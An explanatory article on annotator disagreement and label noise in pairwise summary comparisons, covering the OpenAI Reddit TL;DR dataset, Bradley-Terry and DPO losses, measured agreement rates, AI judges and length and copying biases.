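# Annotator disagreement and label noise in pairwise comparisons of generated summaries

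## How choices between summaries become training data

Training on pairwise comparisons is one of the main ways to teach a language model to summarise. A paid annotator reads a text and two summaries of it and picks the better summary, and training then makes the model more likely to write summaries like the winner. Annotators often pick differently from one another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports the best-known set of such comparisons, collected for Reddit posts, in which two annotators chose the same summary about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The usual training methods nonetheless treat each recorded choice as correct. "Annotator disagreement" means the observed differences between people's choices, while "label noise" means recorded choices that depart from some standard of correctness.

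The Reddit comparisons followed an earlier attempt at OpenAI. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators from the labelling company Scale AI to pick the best of four summaries. Models trained on 60,000 of these labels mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The annotators liked these summaries, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. For the Reddit project, Stiennon and an overlapping team asked annotators to choose between only two summaries and supervised them far more closely.

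### The Reddit task

Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a sentence or two of summary. Stiennon and colleagues started from an existing collection of about 3 million posts with such summaries. They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader can follow, screened out topics such as graphic sex and suicide, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Of the remaining 287,790 posts, they kept the 123,169 whose authors had written a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, and held back about 5% of these for validation. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships, and the r/relationships forum alone supplies 54% of the training posts.

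The length limit exists because a longer summary can cover more of the post, so length can be mistaken for quality. But the limit applies to the summaries that Reddit users wrote, and the summaries in the comparisons vary more in length. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of the whole training pipeline, reports summaries of up to 169 tokens in the comparisons. The median length was 32 tokens for preferred summaries and 30 for rejected ones.

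News articles are more commonly used than Reddit posts, but on the standard news dataset, annotators preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. A model could therefore do well on that dataset by copying, which works badly on Reddit posts.

Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that convey the post as faithfully as possible to someone who reads nothing else. They defined the task so that their own judgment was the standard of correctness from the outset, and they hired annotators because they could not make enough comparisons themselves.

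### How the annotators worked

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and had a few annotators do the same. After discussing the disagreements, they drafted instructions that list qualities such as accuracy and clarity in rough order of importance. They then recruited annotators through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. New annotators received paid training on a shared set of pairs, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers stayed on. Later figures for agreement between annotators and researchers therefore come from people the researchers had selected partly for agreeing with them.

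For each pair, the annotator first saw only the two summaries and wrote a "naive interpretation" of each, describing what someone who hadn't read the post would take it to mean. These notes exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would resolve without noticing. The annotator then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that summary A was better than summary B, or the reverse.

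Each pair usually went to only one annotator, because Stiennon and colleagues wanted as many labels as possible and a second opinion on an old pair takes time that could go to a new one. The exception was a shared pool of questions, which made up about 10 to 20% of each annotator's work. Several people answered each of these questions, so the pool is the main source of the agreement figures for this dataset.

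The researchers compared each annotator with the rest of the pool as a crude measure of quality, and showed annotators the cases on which they had disagreed with others. They sometimes labelled pairs themselves to check the annotators' judgements against their own. They also held office hours, made occasional video calls, dismissed the weakest performers, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Annotators could discuss difficult comparisons with each other there, so their votes may not be fully independent. To detect slow drift in the annotators' taste, the researchers included pairs in most batches that set a summary from one fixed model beside the Reddit user's own. The annotators' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

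Stiennon and colleagues sampled summaries from whatever models they had at the time, collected choices between them, trained a better model and sampled again, with no systematic plan for which summaries to pair. Of the roughly 64,700 labels they list for their final reward models, about 28,200 compare a Reddit user's own summary with a model's, and about 26,800, or just over two fifths, compare two samples from the same model. Two samples from one model tend to be alike, and Ziegler and colleagues had already noted that pairs of similar outputs are the most likely to lack a clear right answer.

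### The released data and their later use

Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons in the release, but Huang and colleagues count 92,858 in the training part alone. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole release in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They found that the training part holds batches 3 to 10, which were used to train the original reward models, and also batch 15, which would account for the surplus. They counted another 84,625 comparisons in the validation part after discarding pairs of identical texts and similar duplicates. Two studies that both used "the TL;DR comparisons" for training may therefore have trained on sets of quite different sizes.

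For Reddit posts, Huang and colleagues count 47 distinct pairings of summary sources in the training part and 241 in the validation part. When a reward model scores lower on the validation pairs, some of the drop comes from unfamiliar sources and does not necessarily reflect bad labels.

The dataset became a standard test bed largely because its short texts take little compute to train on and because, as Huang and colleagues point out, bad summaries usually fail in recognisable ways, by getting facts wrong, leaving out what matters or making things up. Research from 2026 still uses it, mostly as a benchmark for methods. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, reverse a random share of the labels to test whether their training method withstands the noise. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026)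 compares ways of choosing questions to learn the preferences of one annotator picked at random from the data.

The human comparisons are now dated as training data for a good summariser. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared them with synthetic pairs at equal cost, assuming 1.30 dollars per human comparison. Trained on 10,000 TL;DR pairs, which would cost 13,000 dollars at that rate, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 59% against the reference summaries, as judged by another language model. With synthetic pairs costing at most 1,000 dollars, it reached 72%. The gap can't be attributed to the quality of the human labels alone, because a much newer model wrote the synthetic summaries and training began by imitating the preferred summaries in each set.

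### From choices to scores

To learn from choices, a training procedure needs a formula that links them to numbers. Almost all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each summary $y$ of a post $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

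Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The model therefore predicts split votes when two summaries are close in quality.

Giving each summary a single score is a strong assumption. It means that the win rates of A over B and of B over C determine the win rate of A over C, because the score differences add up. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million votes between chatbots and found that votes between two versions of the same chatbot were 1.37 times as decisive, on the log-odds scale, as the scores implied. In the summary comparisons, they estimated a factor of 1.17 for two samples from one model, but fitting the training and validation parts separately gave only 1.02 and 1.08. They do not interpret this as the same effect, so there is little evidence that the assumption fails in this way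 for summaries.

A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, its estimate of $r(x,y)$. Write $y_w$ for the recorded winner of a comparison and $y_l$ for the recorded loser. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the expectation is an average over all comparisons. The loss is small when the winner's score is well above the loser's and large when the order is wrong. Stiennon and colleagues then used the finished reward model to train the policy, the model that writes the summaries. By reinforcement learning they pushed the policy towards summaries with high scores, and they subtracted a penalty as it moved away from the model it had started as. Without that restraint the policy can drift into text unlike anything the reward model has seen, where the scores mean little.

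Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal, high reward with a penalty for drift. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that achieves this goal best has a known form:

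$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible summary. But it depends only on the post, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two summaries of the same post, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the margin $h$ of the policy $\pi$ under training:

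$$h = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right].$$

The margin measures how far the policy has moved towards the recorded winner and away from the recorded loser since training began. The DPO loss for one pair is

$$\ell(h) = -\log \sigma(h) = \log\big(1 + e^{-h}\big),$$

and the full loss is its average over all pairs. The reward-model loss has the same shape, with $h = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$, so most of what holds for ℓ holds for both methods. Its slope is $-\sigma(-h)$. A pair that the model already orders as the label does, by a wide margin, has almost no pull on training, and a pair that it orders the other way pulls hard.

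### One pair from click to loss

The notes accompanying OpenAI's release, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), include one full record. In it, a Reddit user asks about Dutch traffic law after another driver hit his car at an intersection. He wants an investigation into how fast that driver was going. The first summary, written by a trained model, garbles the story, describing the two or three metres the car slid as "2-3m damage". The second, written by the poster, asks how to get an investigation. Before seeing the post, the annotator guessed from the first summary that speeding had caused the accident and noted "Unclear what happened" for the second. The annotator then chose the second summary, with a recorded confidence of 8.

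DPO takes from this record the post, the two texts and the choice. The poster's summary becomes $y_w$ and the model's becomes $y_l$. At the start of training the policy and the reference policy are identical, so $h = 0$ and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, as it is for every pair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 0.1 and that after some training the policy gives $y_w$ a log-probability 4 higher than the reference policy does, and $y_l$ one that is 2 lower. Then

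$$h = 0.1 \times \big(4 - (-2)\big) = 0.6, \qquad \sigma(h) \approx 0.65, \qquad \ell(h) \approx 0.44.$$

If the annotator had chosen the other summary, the same policy would have a margin of −0.6 and a loss of 1.04. The gradient would push the policy toward that other summary and would be nearly twice as large, 0.65 instead of 0.35.

This calculation doesn't use the 8, the notes or the annotator's identity, so a hesitant choice and a confident one produce the same loss. The loss for a single pair keeps falling as the margin $h$ grows, which pushes the model toward predicting that everyone would always choose the poster's summary. In practice, margins stay moderate because the model has to fit tens of thousands of other pairs with the same parameters, and because training is often short (a single pass over the data for the reward models of Stiennon and colleagues).

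### Disagreement and noise

Suppose ten annotators compare two summaries and seven prefer A. If only one of them, chosen at random, had seen the pair, there would have been a 30% chance that the record named B as the winner. Whether that record is wrong depends on the standard. It is wrong judged by the majority vote but correct judged by a researcher who prefers B, and in either case it accurately reports what the annotator thought. If an annotator meant to choose A but clicked B by mistake, however, the record misstates even that annotator's own view.

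Researchers can measure disagreement directly by giving the same pair of summaries to two people. To measure label noise, they need a reference to compare the labels against, which may be a researcher's judgement, a majority vote or, in some experiments, a reward model that they treat as the truth. Ziegler and colleagues reported substantial disagreement even between annotators who understood the task in similar ways and were trying to be consistent.

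The notation of Qu and colleagues keeps the two apart. Let η be the probability that the clean label for a pair, the one free of recording errors, favours A, and let $q$ be the probability that the recorded label does. Disagreement without noise means that η lies somewhere between 0 and 1 while $q$ equals η. Noise moves $q$ away from η. In the simplest case some process reverses each label with the same probability ε, the flip rate, and

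$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\eta + \varepsilon\,(1-\eta).$$

With η at 0.7 and a flip rate of 10%, $q$ is 0.66. An η of 0.66 with no flips would give the same $q$, so the votes on a pair cannot by themselves distinguish the two cases. If enough people voted on the pair, DPO would settle at a margin of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which also happens to be 0.66 here. With clean labels, the margin would be 0.85.

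Qu and colleagues deliberately flip a known share of the TL;DR labels, but they control only the errors they add. The original labels already contain any mistakes the annotators made in 2020, and most of those pairs have only one vote.

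## How often annotators agree about summaries

Two people who compare the same two summaries of a Reddit post choose the same one roughly 70% of the time. The rate falls to perhaps 60 to 65% when both summaries come from a model trained on human choices, and it reaches about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest pairs.

Most of the evidence comes from the two OpenAI projects, by Ziegler and colleagues and by Stiennon and colleagues. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports a test on ten Reddit posts. Chen, Dodda and Yang (2022) measured agreement on summaries of conversations in *Human-in-the-loop Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested how often a language model chooses the same Reddit summary as a human annotator. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) compares two AI judges with each other.

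In the table, a "supervised" model learned by imitating summaries people had written, and a "feedback" model did the same and then went through reinforcement learning on human choices. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B). Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 0 at chance level and 1 at full agreement.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | What they compared | Chance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
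| Ziegler and colleagues | Two annotators | Four Reddit summaries from the starting model | 25% | 46 ± 2% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researcher and annotator | Same | 25% | 38 ± 5% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two researchers | Same | 25% | 61 ± 5% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotator and researcher | Two Reddit summaries from the 1.3B supervised model | 50% | 77 ± 2% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | Same | 50% | 73 ± 4% |
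| Stiennon and colleagues | Two annotators | Same | 50% | 68.6 ± 1.7% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two annotators | Two from the 6.7B supervised model | 50% | 70.8 ± 2.6% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two annotators | Two from the 6.7B feedback model | 50% | 60.4 ± 5.9% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two annotators | Two news summaries from a 6.7B supervised model | 50% | 66.9 ± 4.3% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two annotators | Reddit training data, all sources | 50% | 72% |
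| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotator and researcher | Same | 50% | 73 ± 3% (estimate) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two annotators | A model's summary and the Reddit user's own | 50% | 73 ± 2% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotator and researcher | Same | 50% | 73 ± 3% |
| *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* | Two annotators | Two summaries for each of 10 Reddit posts | 50% | 70% |
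| *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* | Annotator and researchers | Same | 50% | 81.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Two annotators | 150 pairs of dialogue summaries, five possible answers | Kappa of 0 | Kappa of 0.37 |
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 L and an annotator | Reddit pairs with a confident human choice | 50% | 76.1 to 78.0% |
| *Beyond Sparse Rewards* | Two AI judges | Long summaries of video dramas | About 50% | 84.2% |

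### Options, ties and error bars

The agreement figures from 2019 look much lower than later ones partly because annotators in 2019 chose the best of four summaries rather than the better of two. If annotators independently pick summary $i$ with probability $p_i$, two of them agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 25% for four equally likely options and 50% for two.

No fixed rule converts a four-way agreement rate into a two-way rate. If all annotators share the same probabilities and their choices between two summaries follow the Bradley-Terry model, a four-way rate of 46% could come from one outstanding summary, which annotators pick 65% of the time, and three others of equal quality, picked about 12% of the time each. It could also come from two good summaries at 48% each and two bad ones at 2% each. On random pairs from these sets, the same annotators would agree about 62% of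 the time in the first case and 78% in the second. The 46% from 2019 is therefore compatible with a two-way rate below or above the 72% from 2020.

Stiennon and colleagues also excluded every comparison on which either judge was indifferent. For the rest, they ignored the confidence ratings and checked only whether both judges preferred the same summary. People are more likely to be indifferent when two summaries are close in quality, so this rule removes hard pairs and raises the agreement rate. Suppose two judges see 100 pairs, at least one of them is indifferent on 20, and they agree on 60 of the remaining 80. The published rate would be 75%. If the judges had been forced to choose on the excluded 20 and had guessed, they would have agreed on about 10, for an overall rate of 70%.

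*MindTailor* (2026), which is about emotional support rather than summaries, shows how much leaving out ties can raise agreement rates. Its AI judges could name a winner or declare a tie. Three pairings of judges agreed on 66%, 71% and 76% of all items, and on 82%, 86% and 91% of the items that neither judge called a tie. For human judges, the paper cites an earlier study's figures of about 63% with ties and 81% without. The effect on the Reddit figures depends on how often annotators chose the middle of the nine-point scale, which had four grades on either side that let them record even a slight preference.

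Stiennon and colleagues report each rate with ± one standard error, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the reported rate. The lowest rate in their table, 60.4 ± 5.9%, could plausibly be anything from 49% to 72%. About 70 independent comparisons would give an error of that size, while about 750 would give the 1.7-point error on the smaller supervised model's rate of 68.6%. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, so it is larger than either one.

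### Annotators and researchers in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five different annotators. Two of the researchers later answered 100 of these questions, all with texts the model generated before training. On Reddit summaries, the two researchers chose the same summary 61% of the time, but a researcher and an annotator did so only 38% of the time, a gap of more than three standard errors. Annotators agreed with one another 46% of the time, more often than with the researchers, but that difference is only about one and a half standard errors.

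The researchers ran the same check on a second task, in which people picked the most cheerful continuation of a story. Two researchers agreed 62% of the time, about as often as on summaries, while annotators agreed with researchers 44% of the time and with one another 38% of the time. On both tasks, annotators agreed with one another much less often than the researchers did, but they agreed more with one another than with the researchers only on summaries.

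The main text of Ziegler and colleagues' paper gives a different figure for the Reddit task, 46%, as the agreement rate between researchers and annotators, but their detailed table lists that number for pairs of annotators. The main text's figure for the story task, 38%, also matches the table's row for pairs of annotators, so Ziegler and colleagues probably copied both numbers from the wrong row.

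Scale, which supplied the annotators, screened them with benchmark questions on which several of its own trusted annotators had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly. This screening favours people who agree with other annotators. The researchers told annotators briefly that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that isn't in the text.

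### The 2020 comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues based their main agreement figures only on pairs of samples from their 1.3B supervised model, because the researchers had labelled more of these than of any other kind. Annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of the pairs, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the data are consistent with the two rates being equal. Even equal rates would be a great improvement on 2019. The screening had also changed, since these annotators kept their jobs partly by agreeing with the researchers.

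Stiennon and colleagues estimate that annotators agreed with researchers 73% of the time over the whole training set, weighting each annotator by the amount of work they did. This is close to the 72% agreement between annotators. In the comparisons the team used to evaluate its finished models, which set a model's summary against the Reddit user's own, annotators agreed with researchers and with each other 73% of the time.

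Agreement varied widely around these averages. The least skilled annotators agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two samples from the same feedback model. The most skilled annotators agreed with researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs, which were a sample from a supervised model and the Reddit user's summary. The team drew the model samples at a high temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, so pair difficulty alone accounts for much of the variation.

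Discussing comparisons with each other resolved most of the researchers' disagreements and raised their agreement to about 95%. Because they didn't make these judgments independently, the figure shouldn't be read as the true ceiling for the task.

In another check, annotators edited summaries to improve them, and other annotators compared each edited version with its original without knowing which was which. They preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time. The rate was 88.6% when the edit had made the summary longer and 76.2% when it had made it shorter.

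### Two summaries from the same model

Annotators agree more easily when one summary comes from a much better model than the other. To remove this effect, Stiennon and colleagues also calculated agreement rates for pairs in which the same model wrote both summaries at the same temperature. On Reddit posts, annotators agreed on 68.6% of such pairs from the smaller supervised model and 70.8% from the larger one, but the errors are too large to tell these rates apart. The rate on news articles was 66.9%, which is also too uncertain to distinguish from the Reddit rates. The news summaries were also sampled at a lower temperature, which tends to make two samples more alike.

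The 60.4% rate for the feedback model is weak evidence of a real drop in agreement, because it is about 10 points below the rate for the supervised model of the same size and the standard error of that difference is 6.4 points. The researchers' agreement with one another is stronger evidence, since it was also lowest on pairs from a single feedback model. The 6.7B reward model matched an annotator's choice on 69.7 ± 1.1% of pairs from the large supervised model but on only 62.3 ± 2.1% of pairs from the feedback model, a drop of about three standard errors. That drop may also have another cause, because training had pushed the feedback model towards summaries that this reward model scores highly, and a reward model may be less reliable on such summaries.

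If the drop is real, it affects about 8,700 (13%) of the labels used to train the final reward models, since those labels compare two samples from a single feedback model. The share would grow in any project that keeps collecting comparisons between samples from its latest model.

The same-model results also contain an oddity. On the smaller supervised model's summaries, annotators agreed with researchers 77.7% of the time (the 77% given above) but with one another only 68.6% of the time. This can happen if the researchers usually side with whatever most annotators prefer. But in that case the researchers must agree with each other more often still, and there is a formula for how much. Let $c$ be twice the agreement rate minus 1, so that it is 0 at chance and 1 at full agreement. If all the rates describe the same pairs and everyone chooses independently, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality requires

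$$c_{AR}^2 \le c_{AA}\, c_{RR},$$

where A stands for annotators and R for researchers. (Code each vote as +1 or −1 and average it within each group. The three $c$ values are then the mean products of these averages over all pairs.) With $c_{AR} = 0.554$ and $c_{AA} = 0.372$, $c_{RR}$ has to be at least 0.825, and the researchers would have to agree with each other at least 91% of the time. They actually agreed 73 ± 4% of the time.

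Sampling error may explain part of this conflict. The rates may also describe different pairs, since the researchers labelled only some of them and, judging by the error bars, two researchers seldom labelled the same pair. The few pairs that two researchers did label may have been unusually hard. Whatever the reason, these three rates are a poor basis for ranking annotators and researchers by the quality of their judgement.

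Two simple baselines are summary length and ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Always picking the longer summary matched annotators on 54 to 57% of the same-model Reddit pairs and 62% of the news pairs. ROUGE matched them 58% of the time on summaries from the smaller supervised model, 57% on those from the larger one and 50%, no better than chance, on those from the feedback model.

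### Other annotators and other texts

Later measurements with new annotators gave similar rates. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, the researchers chose 31 annotators from the labelling firm Surge AI, partly for how well they agreed with the researchers on comparisons. Seventeen of them then labelled the same ten Reddit posts. As in the earlier measurements, they agreed with the researchers more often (81.0%) than with one another (70%). The 70% figure averages over 136 pairs of annotators but only ten posts, so replacing one post on which everyone agreed with one that split the group 9 to 8 would lower it by about 5 points.

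The same project's reward models give indirect evidence of how much separate groups of annotators agree. A model trained on 5,000 of the new comparisons predicted 73.4 ± 1.9% of the choices in held-out pairs from the same project. The same kind of model trained on 90,000 comparisons from the OpenAI release predicted 68.6 ± 2.0% of the new choices. The model trained on the new data predicted 61.9% of the choices in the OpenAI release, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on the OpenAI data.

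Each reward model did better on its own project's labels, in one case even with a small fraction of the training data. The researchers conclude that the distribution of preferences can vary a good deal between datasets. But the two projects also compared summaries from different models, so the result doesn't show that the two groups of annotators would disagree about the same pair.

Chen and colleagues hired two annotators through Upwork, trained them in three rounds, and had them compare 150 pairs of summaries of 50 everyday dialogues. The annotators had five possible answers, since they could call either summary mostly better or partially better, or call the two equal. Kappa was 0.37 for overall quality and ranged from 0.34 for coverage to 0.38 for coherence across the criteria.

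Chen and colleagues call this "moderate agreement" and cite the scale of Landis and Koch, although that scale labels values between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair". The version of kappa they used treats the answers as unordered categories, so unless they merged the grades first, two annotators counted as disagreeing if one mostly preferred a summary and the other partially preferred it. The figure may therefore understate how often the two preferred the same summary. After this test, the annotators worked separately on the remaining dialogues. The reward model that combined all the criteria matched 69.8% of human preferences.

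*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement under a different design. Three crowd workers ranked six summaries of each text, one written by a person and five by current language models. The texts came from five datasets and included very long documents, groups of documents and legal texts in many languages. The team monitored agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, and set 0.7 as the minimum.

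An alpha for rankings and ratings cannot be converted into the percentage of pairs on which annotators agree, and a minimum agreement rate that a team enforces is different from a rate measured on unfiltered data. The summaries also differed from each other more than two samples from one model do. The crowd workers ranked the human summary above each model's summary in 66 to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

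### AI judges

Lee and colleagues gave models from Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family a Reddit post and two summaries, and recorded the probability of each answer. They asked twice, with the summaries in opposite order, and averaged the results because the models tended to favour one position. The largest model chose the annotator's preferred summary 76.1% of the time with a plain prompt, and 78.0% with detailed instructions and a request to reason before answering. Showing it eight worked examples reduced the rate to 69.8%. Two smaller models reached 73.8% and 62.7%.

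Lee and colleagues compare the model's 78% with the 73 to 77% agreement between humans in the OpenAI project and conclude that the model performs well. The comparison favours the model, because its test included only pairs that the annotator had rated with high confidence (1, 2, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale). It would be fairer to compare the model with human agreement on confident choices. When Stiennon and colleagues selected such choices for their own validation set, they set each annotator's confidence cut-off at the level where they expected 80% agreement with the researchers. The 78.0% is also slightly optimistic because it comes from the best of eleven prompts tested on the same pairs. With 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, the sampling error is under one percentage point.

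A reward model can also serve as an AI judge, and OpenAI's 6.7B reward model agreed with annotators about as often as annotators agreed with each other. On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, it agreed with annotators 70.8 ± 1.8% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 68.6 ± 1.7% of the time. On the other three sets of same-model pairs, the two rates differed by at most two points. The 1.3B reward model agreed with annotators somewhat less often, at rates from 57 to 68%.

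AI judges often agree with each other more than people do. The two OpenAI reward models made the same choice on 78.8% of pairs from either supervised model, which is less surprising given that they learned from the same labels. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, two judges from different model families compared long summaries of micro-dramas, which are serial dramas in very short episodes, and preferred the same summary in 84.2% of pairs. The researchers take this as further evidence that no single model's quirks explain their results, though it doesn't rule out quirks that both models share.

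The same project compared human and AI preferences on 500 outputs from each of two training methods and found that they matched in 88.5% of cases. These outputs may not have been summaries, and a high rate is easier to reach when one method is clearly better. If two judges each independently preferred the same method in a random 85% of pairs, they would agree on about 75% of the pairs.

Liu and colleagues also had the five language models rank the summaries, excluding each model's judgments of its own summaries. The models ranked the human summary above the model-written ones in 70 to 95% of cases, close to the crowd workers' 66 to 90%. But similar win rates do not imply agreement on individual pairs. Two judges who each prefer the human summary 70% of the time might agree on every pair, or on as few as 40%.

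## Why annotators disagree about summaries

Two annotators may choose differently because the summaries are about equally good, because one cares more about brevity and the other about detail, or because one of them is tired. A whole group can also agree and still be wrong by the researchers' standard, as happened at OpenAI in 2019. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a single vote, so they rely mainly on the few pairs with many votes and on their own checks of annotators' choices.

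### Summaries that are nearly equal

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, print two pairs from the OpenAI data that received 22 votes each. The first pair is about a road trip across the US. Both summaries include the question of whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, and the second summary also includes a request for the best route. The vote was 11 to 11.

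In the other pair, the poster is dating a married man. One summary gives his age, and its sentence about what friends see makes little sense to anyone who hasn't read the post. All 22 votes went to the other summary, which explains that he is separated but still lives with his wife, and that the poster's friends don't support the relationship.

Gooding and Mansoor attribute such contrasts largely to the "quality differential", the gap in quality between the two summaries. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts more agreement when the gap is larger. If the votes are independent, a 22 to 0 result would happen less than 5% of the time unless each annotator had at least an 87% chance of picking the winner, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.9 or more. The 11 to 11 result is consistent with any probability between about 28% and 72%, so the scores could differ by as much as 0.9 in either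 direction.

However, an even split doesn't prove that the summaries are close in quality. The second road-trip summary is longer and covers one more question. If half the annotators always preferred fuller summaries and half always preferred shorter ones, the vote would also be 11 to 11, even if nobody found the choice difficult.

Pairs can also be close because both summaries are flawed. Stiennon and colleagues print a randomly chosen pair from their 6.7B feedback model, about a dog owner fighting fleas. A drug called Comfortis is the only treatment that has worked, but the owner worries that it could harm the dogs. One summary wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to, but mentions the wish to avoid harm. The other doesn't mention harm and begins by claiming that nothing has worked. To choose between them, an annotator has to decide which summary's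 flaws are worse.

### Criteria that conflict

Stiennon and colleagues gave their annotators six criteria for a good summary:

- essence: it represents the post well
- clarity: it is easy to read
- accuracy: it contains the same information as the post
- purpose: it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice
- concision: it is short and to the point
- style: it is written like the post

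Annotators were told to give more weight to the criteria near the top of the list, but also that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one off against another and that they would learn this through practice and feedback. A ranking of criteria without weights leaves many cases open, such as when one summary is slightly better on essence but much worse on accuracy.

One of their examples shows the conflict between coverage and accuracy. The poster is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and fears that she will cry and offend her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble with her bridal party. Summary A covers both the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. Summary B is accurate but leaves out most of the post, covering only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four annotators chose A and three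 chose B. The researchers picked this example from ten divided votes because it illustrates the trade-off, so it doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

Ziegler and colleagues described the same difficulty a year earlier. A person may have a clear view of whether a summary is accurate or grammatical, but choosing among several flawed summaries means weighing one defect against another. The researchers found this hard to do consistently themselves. They suggested asking annotators to describe a problem with a summary instead, since two people who disagree about its worst problem may still agree that both problems are real.

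Length and coverage conflict in almost every pair of unequal length. Stiennon and colleagues call the choice of balance between them arbitrary, even within the target range of 24 to 48 tokens. Their feedback models learned to write longer summaries than the supervised models. To estimate how much this helped, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, which can be written as

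$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = s_A - s_B + \gamma \log\frac{\text{length of } A}{\text{length of } B}.$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are scores for the models that wrote the two summaries, and γ is the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero gives the predicted vote for summaries of equal length. By this estimate, length accounts for about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models at 6.7B. After the correction, the larger feedback model still beat the Reddit users' own summaries about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than before.

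Lee and colleagues found a larger effect of length in their own models. Annotators preferred summaries from the policy trained on human feedback to those from the supervised policy 73% of the time, but the first policy's summaries were also longer, averaging 161 characters compared with 132. At equal length, its estimated win rate fell to 61%, so length accounted for about half of its margin above 50%.

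These corrections may remove too much, since some of the extra length was useful. When annotators rated the OpenAI summaries on separate scales, the feedback models' advantage was greatest in coverage. The corrections also measure only the average preference for longer summaries. Annotators disagree when the strength of that preference differs between them, so that one finds an extra detail worth ten more words and another doesn't.

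Other projects might set a different standard. Gooding and Mansoor cite a 2020 survey that found more than 200 variations in the terms used in annotation guidelines. Even within the OpenAI project, the researchers told annotators to care less about fluent sentences when judging news summaries, because the reference summaries had originally been bullet points.

### The copying failure of 2019

Annotators can also share a preference that the researchers never intended, such as a preference for copied text. Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, repeatedly retraining its reward model on new samples as the policy changed. The finished model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

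Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers". One trained model reused the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "so". The untrained model had also skipped such openings.

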